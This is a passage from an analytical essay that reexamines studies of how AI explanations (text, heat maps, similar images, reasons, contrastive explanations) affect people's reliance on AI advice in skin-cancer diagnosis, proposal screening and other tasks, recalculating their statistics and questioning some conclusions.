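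Xu and colleagues write these changes as percentages, but they must be percentage points. The AI was right about 10 photographs and wrong about 2, so the effect of text over all 12 should be (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1)/12, or about 7.7 points, which matches the published figure.

The changes can be converted roughly into RAIR and RSR, assuming that people working alone were equally accurate on the photographs the AI got right and the ones it got wrong, and that people rarely changed an answer the AI agreed with. People working alone were right about 70 per cent of the time. Of every 100 photographs the AI got right, people with text would therefore have started out wrong on about 30 and corrected about 13, a RAIR of 0.44. Of every 100 it got wrong, they would have started out right on about 70 and given up about 21, an RSR of 0.70. The same calculation for the bare prediction gives a RAIR of 0.28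 and an RSR of 0.79, so text made people accept more of the AI's correct advice and also more of its wrong advice.

Whether text helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with showing only the prediction, adding text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, text would still produce more correct answers as long as the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time (6.5/(4.8 + 6.5)). This AI was right 83 per cent of the time, so text increased the number of correct answers overall.

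But accuracy weights all errors equally, and a missed melanoma is much worse than a false alarm. Most of the public's improvement came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points across the four groups. Half of the photographs showed melanoma and the overall improvement was 6 points, so accuracy on melanoma can have risen by only about 1 point, which means the AI did little to prevent missed cancers.

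The advantage of one form over another is also uncertain. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, and the evidence that the AI's errors did more harm with text than with the bare prediction is only just significant (p = 0.035). The estimated extra harm is about 5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

### True details and a false conclusion

Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people shown text did 12 points better than people shown heat maps and 9 points better than people shown similar images. A poor text can't have given them good grounds for the right answer, so they probably followed it because it sounded convincing. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the study, Zewe reports that the public found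 explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

The texts rarely described signs that were absent from the photograph, so invented details were not the main problem. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual-looking but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text correctly described its two halves as not matching. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can have it too. A reader who checked the photograph could well have agreed with the description and become more certain of the wrong answer.

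So an explanation can be easy to check and still mislead. A member of the public can check whether a mole is lopsided, but not whether that kind of lopsidedness is likely to mean cancer. Fok and Weld's film review example has the same problem, since the praise the AI highlights really is in the review but doesn't prove that the AI's conclusion is right.

When the AI was wrong, text explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a possible result. A patient arrives convinced by an AI's wrong diagnosis, and the doctor, who never saw the AI's explanation, has to find out what is wrong and also talk the patient out of a false belief.

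### Doctors with few right answers to lose

Without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points when the AI gave only a prediction and 17.7 points when it also gave text.

Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. They did on average, but the 8-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with text to 4 points better. The study therefore can't show that text made the clinicians' diagnoses worse, and it gives no sign that text improved them.

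Xu and colleagues call the doctors resilient because the AI's wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy. But the doctors were right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so they had few correct diagnoses to give up. A doctor who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. RSR would leave such cases out. Each doctor saw two or three wrong predictions, so even if all 153 had answered before seeing the AI, only about 44 cases would count towards RSR.

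A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise protects people. The students did the same task as the doctors, and they followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students (p = 0.037).

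That label is less reliable than it sounds, because people can miss those diagnoses without deferring to anyone. At 11.5 per cent accuracy, nearly three-quarters of doctors would get all two or three photographs wrong even if they ignored the AI completely. People who know less are more likely to get the label however they treat the AI, so it isn't surprising that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8 per cent against 72.5 per cent among the public).

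The doctors may have had the opposite problem. A doctor who always copied the AI would have been right about 79 per cent of the time, but the doctors' first diagnoses with the AI's help were right only about 33 per cent of the time. Their three answers included the correct diagnosis about 60 per cent of the time, so many doctors probably listed the AI's suggestion below their own. That may be sensible with only a photograph to go on, since a doctor would normally examine the patient next. Still, these doctors lost far more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, and text did not obviously help.

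Text explanations may have helped doctors judge their own reliability. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 for doctors with text explanations, compared with 0.08 for doctors without AI. This would be valuable because doctors who can tell when they are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a specialist. But the comparison is with doctors who had no AI, so it doesn't show that text explanations are better than a prediction alone. The p-value for the 0.49 also implies that it was calculated from only about 26 data points, probably one for each doctor.

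The order of the advice made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either population. Among doctors given text, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. Xu and colleagues see a risk of overreliance in this result, but each of the eight groups had only about 19 doctors, so the difference amounts to three or four people.

### Reasons to turn a proposal down

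Generated text can be just as persuasive in business. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 people to screen 48 real entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. The screeners were 72 MIT Solve staff, reviewers or other affiliates and 156 students or recent graduates.

The screeners used five criteria to decide whether each entry should go through to the next round. Three were factual, such as whether the project had reached the prototype stage. The other two called for judgement, such as whether the entry was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: alone, with pass or fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with those recommendations and written reasons for them.

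GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 entries. The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched its recommendations, including when they hadn't seen them:

| GPT-4's recommendation | Screener alone | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | About 60% | About 65% |

Most of the change came from the recommendation itself. Reasons added nothing when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry, and about 5 points when it recommended rejecting one. Screeners followed recommendations to reject an entry based on judgement 12 points more often when they saw reasons, but reasons made no significant difference when the rejection was based on fact.

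This fits the idea that people rely on persuasive text most when they have no good way to check it. A screener can search the application for a prototype, but nothing in it settles whether the project is good enough. Data on mouse clicks also fit this idea. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen its reasons. The reasons may have prompted them to check. But screeners who already disagreed may also have clicked more to find evidence for their view.

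A timer gave screeners two and a half minutes per entry, and the reasons ran to about 200 words for each of the five criteria. Reading all 1,000 words would take about four minutes at an ordinary speed. Decisions took no longer with reasons than without them, so any time screeners spent on the reasons probably reduced the time they spent on the entry itself. They might not have felt hindered by this, even though they were seeing less of what they had to judge.

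### More good proposals rejected

More agreement with GPT-4 did not mean better decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analysed 3,002 decisions from the experiment. Screeners did better with either kind of AI help than without it, but they did no better with reasons than with recommendations alone. The researchers also warned that reasons may lead people to reject more entries that are unconventional but have high potential.

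A later version of the research makes a stronger claim. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that reasons substantially increased false negatives, which are entries that screeners rejected but a panel of experts thought should advance. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology company Okoone, adds that the panel had four members and that screeners given reasons also let through fewer weak entries. The two effects could roughly cancel out, which would explain why decisions didn't improve overall.

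Neither Wright nor Okoone gives the size of the increase in wrong rejections. It may be modest, judging by the 2025 figures, in which agreement with GPT-4's rejections rose by about 5 percentage points when screeners saw reasons. If the rise was the same whether GPT-4 was right or wrong, screeners wrongly rejected about 5 more of every 100 good entries that GPT-4 had marked for rejection. A much larger increase would mean that the reasons were more persuasive when GPT-4 was wrong.

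Even a modest increase could matter, because outside judges will look again at a weak entry that gets through, but a wrongly rejected entry is out of the competition. The screeners had little at stake, since their pay or course credit didn't depend on their accuracy and about 62 people judged each entry.

The AI's reasons influenced the MIT Solve affiliates as much as the students, whereas the doctors in the skin experiment seemed to resist bad advice better than medical students did. Prior knowledge, which Zewe stresses, may explain the difference. Zewe's article quotes Xu as saying that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. No training lets a screener predict with certainty which early-stage health projects will succeed. But the affiliates' experience was with the competition and not necessarily with health care, and the doctors' low starting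 accuracy may have made them look more resistant than they were, so the two studies may disagree less than they appear to.

### Why ease of use is a poor target

People tend to find written explanations convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn technical explanations into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the originals in 93 per cent of cases for SHAP breakdowns and 90 per cent for counterfactuals. The stories based on SHAP also helped users understand much better how the AI had reached its prediction.

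Generated text can make an explanation clearer, but people who find a text convincing don't always change their decisions. The stories didn't affect whether users agreed with the AI. Text may be the best choice for a developer trying to understand a model, or for a customer who wants to know why a bank refused a loan.

A team that tested explanations by asking which was clearest or most convincing could easily choose the riskiest one. For members of the public checking their own moles, generated text would give the highest average accuracy but also do the most harm when the AI was wrong. By contrast, people in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex but made fewer mistakes with them when the AI was wrong. An explanation that feels helpful can therefore do more harm than one that feels like a burden, so ease of use is a poor target on its own.

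Explanations that take more effort to use aren't necessarily better. Xu and colleagues suggest showing the public similar images, because people have to compare them actively and can't just accept a story. In their results, however, similar images did slightly more harm than heat maps or the prediction alone when the AI was wrong. The differences may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the extra effort protected anyone.

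A likely reason is that every similar image had the diagnosis the AI had predicted. If the AI wrongly predicted melanoma, people saw only melanomas, so even several minutes of comparing them with the photograph would not show them a harmless mole that looked just as alarming. The generated text also supported only the AI's prediction. In the maze experiments, checking the highlighted route was useful because the route could go through a wall, which would be evidence against the AI's answer.

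### Arguments for and against

If one-sidedness is the problem, one possible remedy is to give people the case against the AI's answer too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tests this. Participants had an incentive to judge correctly whether a language model's answers were right. Some saw the model's reasoning trace, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Others saw explanations written after the answer, including one version with arguments both for and against it.

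The researchers measured what they call false trust:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that people judged correct}}{\text{all answers that people judged correct}}$$

Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards both led people to judge more answers to be correct. False trust was very high when people saw only supporting arguments and lowest when they saw arguments on both sides.

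That is encouraging, but lower false trust doesn't always mean better judgement, because the measure ignores the right answers that people reject. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and half of them are right. These invented figures show what might happen:

| Arguments shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For only | 45 | 35 | 35/80 = 44% | 60 |
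| For and against | 20 | 10 | 10/30 = 33% | 60 |

In both rows, people judge 60 answers correctly, counting the right answers they accept and the wrong ones they reject. False trust is lower in the second row because people are more suspicious of every answer. To show that two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers also need to report how many right answers people accept.

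Two-sided arguments also take longer to read. According to Okoone, the researchers who ran the proposal experiment suggest testing reasons for both accepting and rejecting an entry, but a screener with two and a half minutes would struggle to read twice as much text. Similarly, the few sepsis physicians who called the AI a burden had all seen lists of options rather than a single recommendation.

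### Starting from the reader's own answer

An explanation can also leave out whatever the reader already accepts. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) argue that people who ask why an AI chose one option usually want to know why it didn't choose the option they had in mind. They cite research in which clinicians wanted this kind of comparison, for example between an AI's suggestion and the existing standard of care.

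Their own experiment was about choosing exercises. Suppose the AI recommends exercise A for someone who wants to build muscle. An ordinary explanation lists the person's goal, fitness, equipment and preference for being indoors. A reader considering exercise B learns little from most of this list, because B also suits the person's fitness and equipment. A contrastive explanation would be that both exercises are suitable but A is better for building muscle.

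Writing this kind of explanation requires knowing or guessing what the reader was thinking. Buçinca and colleagues built their system in four parts. One model chooses the best exercise, and a second predicts which exercise an average person would choose. A third part identifies how the two choices differ, and a language model puts the difference into words.

They tested the system online with 628 people in five groups. One group had no AI and one had ordinary explanations. The other three had contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with:

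- the predicted choice of an average person
- a randomly chosen alternative
- the participant's own first answer

People who saw the comparison with the predicted choice improved their own skill at the task significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions were no less accurate. Ordinary explanations often teach people nothing. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's decision-making didn't improve even though the AI's explanations contained facts they could have learned from. The comparison with a random alternative seemed to teach people less than the comparison with the predicted choice, but the evidence for this is marginal.

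The group that had to answer first was about as accurate as the group that saw the comparison with the predicted choice, and learned about as much. But its members felt less competent, less autonomous and less connected to the AI. This could be because the friction of answering first felt like an obstacle. It could also be because the system then told them why the AI's choice was better than their own, which is less pleasant than reading about a mistake that people in general tend to make.

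A contrastive explanation is short, which suits someone focused on finishing a task, but its main proven benefit comes later, when the person faces a similar decision without the AI. The worked example of the loan officer leaves out this benefit because it counts only the loss avoided on the current loan. An officer who learns something from each explanation has a reason to read it even when little is at stake, and may also get better at spotting the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning, so it isn't clear how long the improvement lasts.

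A contrastive explanation gives reasons to prefer the AI's choice to the one the reader probably has in mind. This can be particularly damaging when the reader's choice was right, because the reasons count against the answer they should keep. A safer version might also include the ways in which the reader's likely choice is better, so that the reader could compare the two.

Xu and colleagues propose something similar for clinicians, but have not tested it. The system would give a brief reason in routine cases. When the doctor's diagnosis differed from the AI's, it would show more detailed evidence, such as similar cases or conflicting features. If the doctor was right, the most useful evidence would be any feature that didn't fit the AI's answer.
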